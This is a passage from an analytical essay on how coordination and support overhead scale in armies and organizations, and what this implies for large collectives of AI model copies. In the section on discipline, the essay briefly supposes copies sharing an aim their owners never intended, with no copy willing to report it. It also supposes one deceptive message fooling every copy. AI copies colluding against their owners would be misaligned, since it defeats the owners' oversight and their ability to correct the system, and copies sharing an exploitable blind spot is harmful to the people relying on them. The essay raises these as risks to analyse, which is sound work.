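Now suppose that nobody needs life support. Removing the 500 people who provide it leaves a force of 3,346 and a combat share of 30 percent. The force can then shrink further, because those 500 people also needed supplies and supervision, and so did the people who supplied and supervised them. Each member now needs only 0.61 supporters, so the total is 1,000 / (1 − 0.61), or about 2,564, and the combat share is 39 percent. The full reduction is 1,282 people, of whom 500 were in life support, 551 in logistics and 231 in headquarters.

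The 39 percent result assumes that support staff need as much support as fighters do. If only fighters needed support, simple subtraction would be correct and the combat share would rise only to 30 percent. A clerk on a base needs food, housing and a supervisor but uses hardly any ammunition, so the real share is presumably between 30 and 39 percent. Some facilities also cost about the same whether they serve 2,000 people or 3,000.

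If each member needs 0.80 supporters instead of 0.74, the force needed for 1,000 fighters grows from 3,846 to 5,000. An 8 percent increase in support per member therefore makes the whole force 30 percent larger. If each member needed 0.90 supporters, the total would be 10,000. Small increases in support per member could explain a large part of the growth in an army's tail, especially when the tail is already long.

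The combat share in the calculation is the same for 1,000 fighters as for 1,000,000, so this kind of growth is not a diseconomy of scale.

### Officials and headquarters

The growth of headquarters needs a separate explanation, because staffs don't consume fuel the way tanks do. The least flattering one comes from C. Northcote Parkinson, a British historian who published a satirical essay on bureaucracy in The Economist in 1955. Parkinson's law is that work expands to fill the time available. He argued that an overworked official would rather have two subordinates than share the job with a rival, and that the subordinates then make work for each other. He concluded that an office would grow by 5 or 6 percent a year whether or not it had more to do.

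His main example was the Admiralty, the department that ran Britain's Royal Navy. Between 1914 and 1928, the number of large warships in service fell from 62 to 20 and the number of officers and men from 146,000 to 100,000, while the number of Admiralty officials rose from 2,000 to 3,569, a 78 percent increase.

These numbers don't prove much. The number of large warships is a poor measure of an office's workload, particularly when a 1922 treaty limited how many Britain could keep. The navy of 1928 also had to manage aircraft carriers, more submarines and much more radio equipment than it had in 1914. Parkinson also chose his figures to be funny. The number of officials rose from the equivalent of 1.4 percent of the navy's uniformed strength to 3.6 percent, a large relative increase in a small overhead.

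The American record has better examples of headquarters that had little to do. In 1916 Congress limited the size of an infantry regiment, which left no room for all the machine gun companies that planners wanted, so they put the extra companies into separate machine gun battalions. In the field these companies almost always worked directly with the infantry, but McGrath notes that the army kept the battalion headquarters.

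Headquarters also multiplied for a more sensible reason. McNair's system of keeping tank and artillery battalions outside the divisions made them easy to move, but a battalion that might have to work for anyone needed its own staff and supply section, and pools of battalions needed headquarters to oversee them. McGrath counts 145,359 people in the headquarters of these battalions and pools in Europe in 1945, or 42 percent of all headquarters troops there. Without them, the headquarters share would fall from 16 percent to about 10, so this one decision accounts for most of the increase since 1918. The added headquarters gave the Army flexibility, though it may have had more of them than it needed.

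Splitting a force into smaller units had a similar effect. The armored division of 1974 had 11 tank and infantry battalions, up from 6 in the standard armored division of 1945, but the battalions were smaller, and together they had only 55 percent more combat troops. The whole division had grown by 4,389 people. McGrath's table lists 530 of them under combat, 845 under logistics and 3,014 under headquarters.

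After 1974 the headquarters share declined. Parkinson's theory would not predict this without outside pressure, but Congress had applied some by complaining about the number of headquarters in Europe. By 1986 the armored division had 979 fewer headquarters troops than in 1974, though it was larger overall. McGrath suggests that there were more headquarters by then but that each was smaller. The cuts support part of Parkinson's case, since the Army could hardly have made them if every position had been essential, but they also show that the growth wasn't inevitable.

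Bureaucracies seem to shrink more slowly than the forces they manage. Gansler and Lucyshyn report that the number of American generals and admirals fell by 10 percent between 1990 and 2010, while active-duty personnel fell by more than 30 percent. Task & Purpose's *Why military officers are commanding fewer enlisted troops than ever before* quotes the summary of a proposed 2016 law, which says that the force had shrunk by 38 percent in thirty years while the ratio of four-star officers to the rest had grown by 65 percent. Those figures mean that the number of four-star officers had hardly changed, and the ratio rose because the rest of the force shrank.

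Politicians have repeatedly tried to cut senior officers. Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel ordered a 20 percent cut in top officers and senior civilians in 2013. The law proposed in 2016 would have cut generals and admirals by 25 percent, but Congress did not pass that provision. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a cut of at least 20 percent in four-star positions. Such cuts are mostly about rank, because there were only 38 four-star officers in 2018 and removing a few of them eliminates many jobs only if their staffs are cut too.

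Officers as a whole have also become a larger share of the force over a longer period. Task & Purpose gives a ratio of up to 20 enlisted troops per officer in the Spanish-American War of 1898 and 4.7 in recent figures. It cites research by RAND, a policy institute, that attributes the change to new technology that takes skilled people to run and to the need to coordinate forces of millions. The second reason may explain the change up to 1945, but the ratio kept falling as the military shrank. The number of officers is also an imperfect measure of coordination, because many officers are pilots, doctors and engineers.

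### Better communications, larger headquarters

McGrath observes that headquarters grew as communications improved, even though a commander with a radio doesn't need a messenger and fewer clerks can track supplies with a computer. In 1918, a division of 28,105 people had a headquarters of 304. The division that the Army designed in 2004 was smaller, at about 22,000, but its headquarters had about 1,000.

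Part of this growth follows from the definitions. McGrath counts most signal units as headquarters, so an army that installs more communications equipment gets a larger headquarters share because it needs people to run the equipment. The headquarters of 2004 included a signal and security company and its own cooks and mechanics.

Better communications also gave commanders more to do. When orders traveled by horse, a headquarters could not usefully direct a battery of guns miles away, so it did not need staff for that. Once it could hear from every unit, it could ask for more reports, change plans more often and control more specialized units. The number of messages grew even as each one became easier to send. The headquarters of the 2004 division was also split among several command posts, which had to keep in touch with each other.

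The evidence is mixed. The Army's Stryker brigades, which use wheeled armored vehicles, received digital command and control equipment around the turn of the century. McGrath gives them a headquarters share of 18 percent, compared with 25 percent for the armored division of 1986. But the standard armored brigade of 2004 had 24 percent, and the division built around such brigades had 32 percent. Digital communications may have helped lower the Stryker brigades' share, but other parts of their design were also new.

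For AI collectives, easy communication does not guarantee little coordination. Sending a message may take a tenth of the effort it once did, but the total effort also depends on how many messages there are and how long they take to read. Army commanders seem to have used most of the effort saved to coordinate more closely. That may have been worth it if the fighting units became more effective, but the headquarters share does not measure effectiveness.

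### Is size a cause?

Among McGrath's seven forces, the two with around two million people have the lowest headquarters shares, 8 and 16 percent, and the smallest force, in Germany in 1974, has the highest. This is the opposite of what we would expect if coordination became much harder as a force grew.

This does not mean that size makes coordination easier, because the two largest forces are also the two earliest, and headquarters grew everywhere between 1918 and 1974. The other five forces range only from 187,000 to 355,000 people, and their headquarters shares have no clear relation to their size. The force in Germany was also a peacetime garrison, which may have kept some headquarters for reinforcements that would arrive only in a war.

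A better test is to compare a single division with the whole force it belonged to. Both come from the same period and have similar equipment, but the whole force is many times larger.

| Year | Headquarters share of a division | Headquarters share of the whole force | Size of the force compared with the division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1918 | 7% | 8% | 66 times |
| 1945 (infantry) | 18% | 16% | 154 times |
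| 1953 | 20% | 24% | 18 times |
| 1968 | 31% | 30% | 19 times |
| 1974 (armored) | 35% | 38% | 12 times |
| 1991 (armored) | 25% | 28% | 20 times |

The two shares are never more than 4 points apart. In 1945 the whole force was 154 times as large as an infantry division, or slightly more than seven doublings. If the headquarters share had risen by even 2 points with each doubling, it would have been about 33 percent instead of 16.

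This is the best evidence in the series that coordination did not take up a much larger share of the force as size increased, but it has limits. The divisions are part of the whole force, so the two columns are not independent. A large force also has many supply troops, who may need less direction than combat troops and could hide an increase elsewhere. Most importantly, armies organize themselves so that most soldiers never have to coordinate with most others. A truck company in Normandy did not need to know what an infantry company in the Ardennes was doing. Other kinds of work may be harder to divide.

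The 1918 figures also suggest that the increase in headquarters share happens between the battalion and the regiment. An infantry battalion of 1,027 had a staff of 3, or 0.3 percent, though it relied on its regiment for communications. The regiment of 3,770 had a headquarters share of 9 percent, about the same as the whole army in France, which was nearly 500 times as large.

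## How coordination cost grows with the number of members

An army can grow much larger without its headquarters share rising much, if most units deal only with the ones directly above and below them. Groups that work in other ways can lose far more to coordination. In the simplest models, the output of a million members ranges from 900,000 times that of one member down to no more than that of one member, depending on how they divide the work and how often they have to agree.

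### Supervisors in a hierarchy

A supervisor's span of control is the number of subordinates they direct. If every supervisor has a span of s, then N workers need N/s supervisors, who need N/s² supervisors of their own, and so on up to one person at the top. The total number of supervisors is very close to N/(s − 1), so supervisors make up about 1/s of the whole organization.

If each supervisor has a span of 10, a million workers need 100,000 direct supervisors, with higher layers of 10,000, 1,000, 100, 10 and 1. That makes 111,111 supervisors in six layers, or 10 percent of the 1,111,111 people in the organization. Even in a single team of ten workers and one supervisor, supervisors make up 9 percent. The share depends much more on the span than on the size of the organization. A span of 5 would raise it to nearly 20 percent, and a span of 20 would lower it to about 5 percent.

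The arithmetic is the same as for an army's support troops, who need support themselves, but it leaves out the time that workers spend with their supervisors. If a supervisor divides the whole working day equally among private meetings with ten people, each of them also spends a tenth of the day in a meeting. Coordination then takes up about 19 percent of the group's total time instead of 10 percent. That share is also nearly the same for groups of every size.

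### Losses between layers

A hierarchy gets deeper as it grows. If each manager supervises 10 people, every tenfold increase in the number of workers adds a layer. The economist Oliver Williamson argued in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967) that the resulting loss of control limits how large a firm can become. He defined control as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively satisfies. If that fraction is a at each step, then a^k remains after k steps. At 90 percent per step, a million workers under six layers of managers would carry out 0.9^6, or 53 percent, of what the person at the top intended. A billion workers would need nine layers and would carry out 39 percent.

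Williamson took the idea partly from experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, in which people retold a passage or copied a drawing one after another. After eighteen people had each copied the previous person's version, a drawing of an owl had become a recognizable cat. A hierarchy distorts reports on their way up in the same way as orders on their way down. The person at the top also has limited time to read, so they know less about each part of the organization as the number of parts grows.

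In this model the loss slows the growth of output but never reverses it. Each new layer multiplies the number of workers by 10 and their useful output by 9. Cost limits the firm's size. Suppose a worker who carried out the top manager's intentions perfectly would produce output worth twice the cost of employing that worker and a share of the supervisors. With a million workers, the firm still makes a small profit on each one. With ten million, control falls to 48 percent, so it loses money on each one.

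A wider span reduces the number of layers but leaves each supervisor less time per subordinate. With a span of 100, a million workers need three layers instead of the six needed with a span of 10. Three steps that each pass on 81 percent of the message lose as much as six that each pass on 90 percent, so the flatter organization has better control as long as a supervisor with 100 subordinates can get more than 81 percent of the message across to each.

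The economists Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller disputed the whole argument with a model in which organizations could grow forever without losing efficiency, because effective monitoring would correct some of the errors. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015) reject this in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, arguing that a copy can never be more faithful than its original. That is true when people hear only from the person before them in a chain, but a chief executive can also send the same document to every employee, or visit a factory and see what it is making. Either would repair errors from several layers at once, so the 53 percent figure is better treated as a pessimistic case than as a typical one.

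Calvo and Wellisz argued that control loss need not limit a firm's size if employees cannot tell when someone is checking their work. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn consider this result mathematically refuted. Even if it holds, it mostly deals with employees who would slack off when nobody was looking, and employees may also work hard on the wrong thing because they misunderstood an instruction.

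### When everyone talks to everyone

A group of n members contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Ten people make 45 pairs and a thousand make 499,500. Suppose every pair has to talk for one minute a day and everyone has an eight-hour workday. In a group of ten, each person spends nine minutes talking. In a group of 241, each person spends half the day talking, and the group does about as much work as 120 people who never talk. Output peaks at this size, because each additional member takes more time from the others than they contribute. With 481 people, nobody has any time left to work.

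Fred Brooks, who managed the development of a large operating system at IBM in the 1960s, observed that adding people to a late software project makes it later, partly because the number of pairs grows and partly because somebody has to train the newcomers. Suppose ten programmers have two months of work left and ten more join them. The newcomers take a month and a half to learn the project, and each takes up half of an experienced programmer's time. Over that period the original team does 7.5 person-months of work instead of 15. All twenty then take about 0.6 months to finish the remaining 12.5, and the project ends a few days later than it would have without the newcomers. If training took only a month, the project would end about a week early.

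A group trains each newcomer only once, so training slows a project down without making large groups less efficient than small ones. Conversations between pairs of members continue for as long as the group exists, and each member has more of them as the group grows.

### Waiting for a shared step

Computer engineers have studied the same problem with processors, which also have to wait for each other and exchange data. In 1967 Gene Amdahl pointed out that if a fraction a of a job has to be done in sequence, N processors can finish it at most N/(1 + a(N − 1)) times as fast as one. The speedup never exceeds 1/a, however large N becomes.

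Suppose a writer takes 99 minutes to write a page, and an editor then takes one minute to approve it. One writer finishes a page every 100 minutes, and a is 0.01. The editor can approve at most 100 pages in that time, so any number of writers will produce at most 100 times as much as one. With 1,000 writers, the formula gives 91 times as much.

*A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions* (Gunther, 2008) shows that the formula describes the worst case, in which all the writers hand in their pages at once and wait for the editor. Staggering the deadlines would help if the number of writers is moderate, but raising the ceiling would take something like a second editor.

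Amdahl's law also assumes the job stays the same size. John Gustafson's version lets the job grow with the group while the sequential part stays fixed. For example, planning a survey may take one day whether the surveyors visit ten villages or 10,000. The gain is a + (1 − a)N, or about 990 for 1,000 members instead of the 91 under Amdahl's law. Amdahl's version suits a collective with one urgent job, and Gustafson's suits one that takes on more work as it grows.

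Gunther's own formula, the universal scalability law, adds a cost for keeping members consistent with each other:

output = N / (1 + a(N − 1) + bN(N − 1))

The a term represents waiting for something shared. The b term grows with the number of pairs, as in Brooks's argument. In the example, the b term would apply if the editor had to check each page against what everyone else was writing. With b = 0.000001, each additional writer makes an approval take 0.01 percent longer. An approval then takes 66 seconds with 1,000 writers, two minutes with 10,000, and an hour and 41 minutes with a million. The table gives output as a multiple of what one member produces, with a = 0.01 throughout.

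| Members | Pairs | Output if b = 0 (Amdahl) | Output if b = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 50 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 91 | 83 |
| 10,000 | about 50 million | 99 | 50 |
| 100,000 | about 5 billion | 99.9 | 9 |
| 1,000,000 | about 500 billion | nearly 100 | 1 |

Output peaks when N is √((1 − a)/b), which here is about 1,000 members. A group of 10,000 produces no more than a group of 100, and a group of a million produces no more than a single member working alone.

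These values of a and b are illustrative and do not come from measurements of people or AI. The result is very sensitive to them. If a were one in a million and b one in a trillion, a million members would produce about 333,000 times as much as one.

Gunther calls the law universal because it can describe any computer system. In the law, a system's design affects only the values of a and b, and a reorganization changes both. If the writers split into a hundred groups, each with its own editor and book, the curve for the original group no longer applies. So measurements of fifty AI instances that all edit one document would be of little use for predicting how a million instances in separate teams would perform.

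In Gunther's examples, searching text in parallel has almost none of either cost, because no processor changes anything that another needs. Online reservation systems have both, because many users want to change the same records and two of them must not get the same seat.

### The same discovery twice

The economist Phil Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that doubling the number of researchers need not double the rate of progress. Two researchers who make the same discovery produce only one discovery, unlike two bakers who make the same kind of loaf and end up with two. Researchers therefore have to find different useful things to do at the same time and then put the results together.

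A simple model shows how quickly duplication can grow. Suppose there are M promising directions, and each of N researchers picks one at random without knowing the others' choices. On average they explore M(1 − (1 − 1/M)^N) directions. If there are 1,000 directions, 1,000 researchers explore about 632 of them and 2,000 explore about 865, so doubling the researchers adds only 37 percent. With 10,000 researchers, nearly every direction is explored, and more researchers add almost nothing until somebody thinks of new directions.

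Copies of one model might duplicate more work than if they chose directions at random, since they tend to favor the same ideas. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Assigning each copy a different direction would avoid most of the duplication, but someone would have to draw up the list and keep it current. As a collective grows, it can therefore end up with either more coordination work or more repeated work.

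*MACC* (2026), a paper on how AI research agents might organize themselves, predicts that many agents starting without suitable institutions will repeat a lot of work. It attributes duplication among human scientists partly to competition for priority, which encourages them to keep results to themselves. AI copies with common goals would not have that motive, but they could still repeat each other's experiments if they had no record of what others had tried.

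Forecasters usually represent this with an exponent, so that N parallel researchers count as N^λ. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* uses 0.6 as its middle estimate of λ, so 30 times as many researchers provide about 7.7 times as much research labor. After allowing for limited computing power for experiments, Forethought finds that having 30 times as many researchers would make software progress 2.8 times faster, while making the existing researchers think 30 times faster would make it 5.5 times faster, because a faster researcher doesn't duplicate anyone's work.

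*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that 100 times the research effort over one year is worth a speed-up of about 30 times, which it calls conservative. That implies an exponent of 0.74. A millionfold increase in researchers would be worth about 4,000 times as much labor with an exponent of 0.6, and about 27,000 times as much with an exponent of 0.74.

Both exponents may be too low for AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites work by Ekerdt and Wu, who attribute about half of the apparent duplication penalty to a fall in average ability as more people become researchers. Adding copies of a model causes no such fall, because every copy is equally able.

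Trammell objects instead that a power law allows progress to become as fast as you like if you add enough researchers. In his example, a robot factory takes on more and more engineers, but no number of them can double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. AI research has similar limits. Part of an experiment has to wait for earlier computations to finish, and a million researchers need plans that don't overlap.

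Trammell proposes that useful research effort equals the number of researchers or the number that current methods of dividing and combining work can absorb, whichever is smaller. If those methods can absorb 10,000 researchers, the next 990,000 add nothing until the methods improve. He expects AI researchers to be much easier to coordinate than people, which would immediately raise the limit a great deal but not remove it.

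He doesn't know where the ceiling is, and says that hardly anyone has studied it. One experiment he suggests is to give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for the same length of time and see when extra agents stop helping. In an earlier interview with Epoch AI, a research organization where he now works, he also said that a constant penalty could be too pessimistic, because developers could build one mind several times larger instead of adding several separate ones, and its parts would not have to communicate in words.

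### What happens in real organizations

Sociologists have argued for decades about whether large organizations need proportionally more administrators. Peter Blau studied American public employment agencies and proposed in 1970 that size has two opposite effects. Each supervisor in a large organization can direct more people, which lowers the administrative share. But a large organization also has more kinds of departments, and the work of coordinating them offsets some of that reduction.

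*A model of classical organizational structure*, which derives its results from standard management principles, contradicts Blau. In that model, the administrative share rises with size and falls only during temporary stages of growth. Both patterns can appear in the same simple hierarchy. With a span of 10, ten workers need one supervisor, who makes up 9 percent of the organization. An eleventh worker requires a second supervisor and someone above them both, which raises the share to 21 percent. At 100 workers the share is back down to 10 percent, and the next hire raises it to 12. Researchers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the effect of growth, because the share falls between 11 and 100 workers but rises between 10 and 101.

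Recent studies use much more data. In *How much regulation do we need from genomes to society?*, Yang, Kempes and colleagues (2024) fitted the number of managers in an organization to N^β, where N is the number of employees. If β were 1, managers would make up the same share of employees at every size. They did the same for lawyers in American cities.

| Group | Number studied | Exponent | Change in share when size rises tenfold |
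|---|---|---|---|
| Managers in US federal agencies | 121 | 0.94 | falls by 13% |
| Managers in Norwegian companies | 802 | 0.91 | falls by 19% |
| Managers in US universities | 1,344 | 0.85 | falls by 29% |
| Managers in South Korean companies | 2,759 | 0.72 | falls by 48% |
| Lawyers in US cities | 422 | 1.28 | rises by 91% |

Their explanation is that a group can tolerate a conflict between two members, appoint someone to manage it, or separate the two. If any member can get in any other's way, the number of conflicts grows with the number of pairs, and so does the need for managers. In one example they calculate, such a group can't usefully exceed about 200 members. Dividing the group into departments prevents most of the conflicts, and the number of managers then grows only in proportion to the group's size. Companies are divided this way, but a city's residents can get into disputes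 with almost anyone.

The results for managers are good evidence against the idea that large organizations are always top-heavy, but they don't show that coordination as a whole takes proportionally less effort as organizations grow. Yang and colleagues point out that ordinary employees also spend time following an organization's procedures, which a count of managers misses. *What makes Individual I's a Collective We; Coordination mechanisms & costs* (Yoon, Yang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which university faculty spent about 45 percent of their working hours on meetings, email, scheduling and administration.

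The comparison also covers only existing organizations. Companies that coordinated badly may have stayed small or gone bankrupt, which would make growth look easier than it is. Comparing large and small companies does not show what would happen to one company as it grew.

Organizations with a wider variety of occupations had more managers than expected for their size, as Blau's theory suggests. The correlation was 0.59 across industries but only 0.20 across federal agencies. An older paper, *Size, Technology, Complexity, and Structural Differentiation*, proposed that the scope of an organization's task, more than its size, determines how finely it divides its labor, but its data supported only a moderate effect of either.

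Wikipedia records coordination among ordinary contributors as well as by administrators. Yoon and colleagues compared articles with different numbers of contributors. Administrator activity grew with the number of contributors with an exponent of about 0.9, and the activity of automated programs with an exponent of 0.7. But the length of discussion pages and the number of times contributors undid each other's edits both grew with an exponent of about 1.3, so ten times as many contributors produced about 20 times as much discussion. Measuring only administrator activity would have made larger groups look easier to coordinate, because that activity grew more slowly than the number of contributors.

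Edits grew almost exactly in proportion to contributors, so other people undid a rising share of them. Yoon and colleagues calculate that one edit in three would be undone at about 16,500 contributors, and that an article with 642,000 would make no progress. These figures probably exaggerate the effect of size, because the contributor counts include people who left years ago and because the articles with the most contributors tend to be controversial (the largest is about George W. Bush). The exponent for discussion was about 1.1 for mathematics and 1.5 for history, so some of the apparent effect of size comes from disagreement.

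Yoon and colleagues also found that contributors form clusters and interact mostly within them. Suppose N contributors form N^m clusters, and everyone in a cluster deals with everyone else in it. Each cluster has N^(1 − m) members, so total interactions grow as N^m × N^(2(1 − m)), or N^(2 − m). If the whole group is one cluster, m is 0 and the exponent is 2, as in Brooks's argument. If clusters stay the same size as the group grows, m and the exponent are both 1, and coordination takes a fixed share of the group's work.

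On Wikipedia m was about 0.7, which gives the observed exponent of 1.3. Yoon and colleagues used the 1.3 to infer how densely people interact within a cluster, so the match doesn't test the model. But the formula still shows why two groups of the same size can need such different amounts of coordination.

### Which model fits which work

The main condition is whether the work divides into parts that stay small as the whole grows.

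| How members depend on each other | Example | What happens as the group grows |
|---|---|---|
| Hardly at all | Answering separate customers | Output grows in proportion |
| Within small teams that report upward | Building many similar houses | Overhead stays close to a fixed share |
| On orders retold at each layer | A campaign directed by word of mouth | Useful output per member falls with each layer |
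| On one shared step | Pages that need the same editor's approval | Output levels off |
| On everyone's latest decisions | One document that all members rewrite | Output peaks and then falls |
| On finding something new | Research on a single problem | Repeated work increases until new directions open up |

A large project usually includes several of these. Aircraft designers can work on the seats and the engines separately for months, but both add to the airplane's weight, so the two teams occasionally have to agree on it.

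How often members have to agree matters too, though less than whom they have to agree with. Suppose each of a million AI instances writes a 1,000-token report every day. If every instance reads every report, each has to read a billion tokens a day. Switching to weekly reports cuts that to an average of 143 million a day. If the instances instead work in teams of ten, and each supervisor condenses ten reports into one before passing it up, no instance reads more than 10,000 tokens of reports a day.

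Summaries reduce reading by leaving out details. A second-layer supervisor reads 10,000 tokens about the work of 100 instances, which together wrote 100,000. This works well if most details matter only to the team that wrote them. But if the engine team adds 40 kilograms and its supervisor's summary leaves that out, the team designing the landing gear won't know about it.

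## Which burdens copying removes

An AI collective would not need the kitchens and barracks in an army's tail, because its members are software, whether or not they are copies of one model. Copying matters more for the parts of the tail that exist because recruits arrive with different skills and aims. It helps least where members have seen different things, since a copy knows no more than a soldier does about events it didn't observe.

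### Recruitment and training

Recruiting, training, medical care and administration account for 24 percent of the people needed to field a regular armored brigade, by the Congressional Budget Office's count.

Copying removes the need for recruitment, because an operator who wants another worker only has to load the weights onto another machine. It also reduces the cost of training per worker, because the operator pays to train the model once, while an army pays to train each mechanic. Suppose that teaching a model to diagnose engine faults costs as much as running 1,000 copies for a year. Training would then account for half of total spending if 1,000 copies used the skill for a year, but only about 0.1 percent if a million did.

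In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Dwarkesh Patel infers that an AI company could give its workers far more training than any employee gets now, such as doctorates in every relevant field and decades of business case studies. He also expects companies to copy whole teams that have worked well together. Army units spend a lot of time practicing together, and a copied team could skip some of that because it would start with a division of labor that already works. It would still have to learn its new assignment.

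What a copy learns on the job is harder to pass on. After an instance has spent a month with a factory's machines, that experience is in its context or in written notes, but its weights haven't changed. The developer could train the model further on the notes so that every later copy has the knowledge. But nobody has a dependable way to do this continually for a million instances without weakening the model's existing abilities, so for now each copy needs a briefing.

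### Food, rest and supplies

McGrath counts 13 percent of the American force in Iraq and Kuwait in 2005, including contractors, as life support. AI instances need no meals, housing or recreation. Removing life support would raise the combat share of that force by 4 to 13 percentage points, depending on how much support the support staff need. Instances also don't need medical units, which McGrath counts as logistics. If a chip fails, the operator can restart the instance on another machine from its last saved state, losing only the work done since that save.

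Some of this burden moves instead of disappearing, because the machines need power, cooling and repair. Logistics was the largest part of the force in Iraq and Kuwait, at 43 percent, and how much of it a collective needs depends on its work. A collective that writes software needs no fuel trucks or ammunition, but one that flies drones or runs warehouses needs nearly all of the spare parts that human operators would. Copies can replace the clerk who orders a rotor blade, but a person or machine still has to deliver it.

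Copies don't draw salaries or pensions, and any copy can fill any post, so nobody has to search personnel files for a lieutenant who speaks Arabic. The operator still has to decide how much computing power each task gets and log what each instance did and had access to. An army keeps a file on each soldier for years, but an instance may run for only ten minutes, so a large collective could have shorter records than an army and many more of them.

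Eliminating leave and rotation may save more than any of these. A post staffed around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, which is more than four people can do at 40 hours each, but one instance can do all of it. Whole units also need rest. If each unit spends two years at home for every year abroad, the army needs three units to keep one abroad. McGrath's figures for forces abroad leave out the two at home, so they understate how much an army would save if its soldiers never got tired.

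Long work does cause one problem for an instance by filling up its context. Claude Code, a programming tool made by Anthropic, lets users choose the size, between 100,000 and a million tokens, at which an instance's context is condensed. This is much like one worker leaving notes for the next at the end of a shift. Anything left out of the condensed version is lost, even though the same weights do the work before and after.

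### Discipline and conflicts of interest

Copies of one model start with the same aims as well as the same skills, which is central to Patel's case for large savings. He imagines a Google run by copies of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The human Pichai cannot directly oversee 200,000 employees, so he depends on filtered reports. In the AI version, copies of him replace all 30,000 middle managers, plan every product, review every change to the code and handle every negotiation. Every copy would put the company's interests ahead of a department's and have the judgment to see what matters most. Patel concludes that the company would have no principal-agent problem, the economists' term for what goes wrong when people act for someone else but have aims of their own.

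If he is right, much of management would be unnecessary. Companies use bonuses, audits and promotion rules partly to keep employees working towards the company's goals, and armies have military police and courts-martial for similar reasons. Managers who weren't competing for promotion would have less reason to hide bad news. They would also lose the motive Parkinson described for appointing two subordinates, which was to avoid sharing a job with a rival.

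But copies with the same aims can still disagree, because they know different things. Suppose one copy runs Google's maps and another runs its advertising, and both ask for the same block of computing power. Each has spent a year reading its own department's figures and honestly concludes that its department would make better use of it. Another instance then has to read both cases and decide. Instructions can also make copies work against each other. A copy told to increase sales and one told to reduce refunds may treat the same angry customer differently.

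Patel makes an exception for shareholders. They would know as little about the company as they do today, while the AI managers would know everything, so he expects conflict between the two groups to get worse. Discipline would therefore be needed less within the company and more between the company and its owners. Copying makes this problem harder because a human company that cheats its owners usually contains some people who object, whereas if the copies share an aim that the owners never intended, every colleague who might report it has the same aim.

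Copying an executive also copies the executive's mistakes. Suppose each reviewer of a plan misses 10 percent of its errors. If the reviewers miss errors independently, three of them together miss only 0.1 percent. But if half of what each one misses is due to a blind spot they all share, 5 percent of the errors get past any number of reviewers. Copies of one model probably share more blind spots than officers who grew up and trained in different places, even though the copies' contexts differ and their output is usually somewhat random. An enemy who finds a message that deceives one copy can try it on all the others.

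Using a different model as the reviewer would help if it doesn't have the same blind spots, but the collective would then lose some of the advantages of being copies.

### Command and intelligence

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, also expect AI to make central control more efficient, but for different reasons from Patel's. They start with Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that no central planner could run an economy well, because the necessary knowledge is scattered among people on the spot and much of it is hard to put into words. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI weakens this argument by turning more local know-how into data that a company can send to headquarters, and by giving headquarters the capacity to use it.

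They find early signs of this in retail. In the 1980s, a central computer system at Mrs. Fields Cookies sent each shop instructions on when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. From 1987, Walmart connected its stores by satellite to headquarters, where managers decided what each store would stock.

A central office also reduces the number of links. If n members each deal only with the center, they need n links, instead of the n(n − 1) they would need to all deal with each other, counting each direction separately.

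The center then has to cope with everything that arrives, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig include this limit in their model. There are N local managers, and headquarters can process information about only K of their operations. Coordination by headquarters multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort by λ. Without headquarters, a manager working alone could get a fraction α of the uncoordinated value. Central ownership is certain to be better when

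λ > (N / K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With 1,000 shops, an α of 0.5 and a headquarters that can process all of them, coordination has to make the managers' effort about 1.5 times as valuable. If headquarters can process only 100 shops, coordination has to make that effort 15 times as valuable.

The formula includes α because managers who own their shops have more reason to improve them. A copy of a model has no income of its own to protect, so α could plausibly drop out in an AI collective, leaving λ > N/K. If headquarters could process everything, any benefit from coordination would justify central control. This extension of the model further strengthens the case for centralization, but only if K is large.

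Brynjolfsson and Hitzig put the contexts of recent models at roughly 200,000 to a million tokens. An instance with a million-token context could read 1,000-token reports from 1,000 others at once. A million workers would then need only two layers of supervisors. These 1,001 supervisors would make up 0.1 percent of the collective, compared with 10 percent if each supervisor directed ten instances. Orders would also lose less information, because they would pass through two steps instead of six.

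However, counting supervisors exaggerates the saving. The million workers write a billion tokens of reports in either case, and the lowest layer of supervisors has to read them all. The higher layers read another 111 million tokens if each supervisor has ten subordinates and one million if each has 1,000. The wider span therefore eliminates 99 percent of the supervisors but only about 10 percent of the reading. If a supervisor read its subordinates' full contexts instead of short reports, and each subordinate had used 200,000 tokens, the supervisor would have room for five contexts.

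Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give several reasons why some decisions would stay local even in an economy run by AI. Signals take time to travel, so a rover on Mars or a trading program has to act without waiting for headquarters. Models trained on past data do worse in rare situations, and nobody can write instructions for every contingency. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect these cases to cover a shrinking share of the economy if models and communications keep improving.

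Hayek's point about local facts still applies to copies, in a simpler form. A copy at headquarters has the same judgment as a copy at a river crossing, but it can't account for the bridge being out until the other copy reports it. Copying therefore doesn't replace the observing part of an army's intelligence work. Copies could take over most of the interpreting, such as watching drone video, although the tokens they use for it still count as part of the tail.

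### Copying the weights alone

Instances on a network can reach each other easily, so they need little of the work that signals troops do in an army. Most of their communication effort goes into writing and reading messages, and the amount depends on how much of an existing instance the operator copies. Copying only the weights takes the fewest resources and gives every instance the same abilities and an empty context.

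Coding tools often do this when one instance hands part of a job to another, known as a subagent. In Claude Code, an ordinary subagent receives its own instructions, a message describing the task and some standing information about the project. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) explains that it doesn't see the conversation that led to the task. The delegating instance therefore has to put everything relevant into a briefing.

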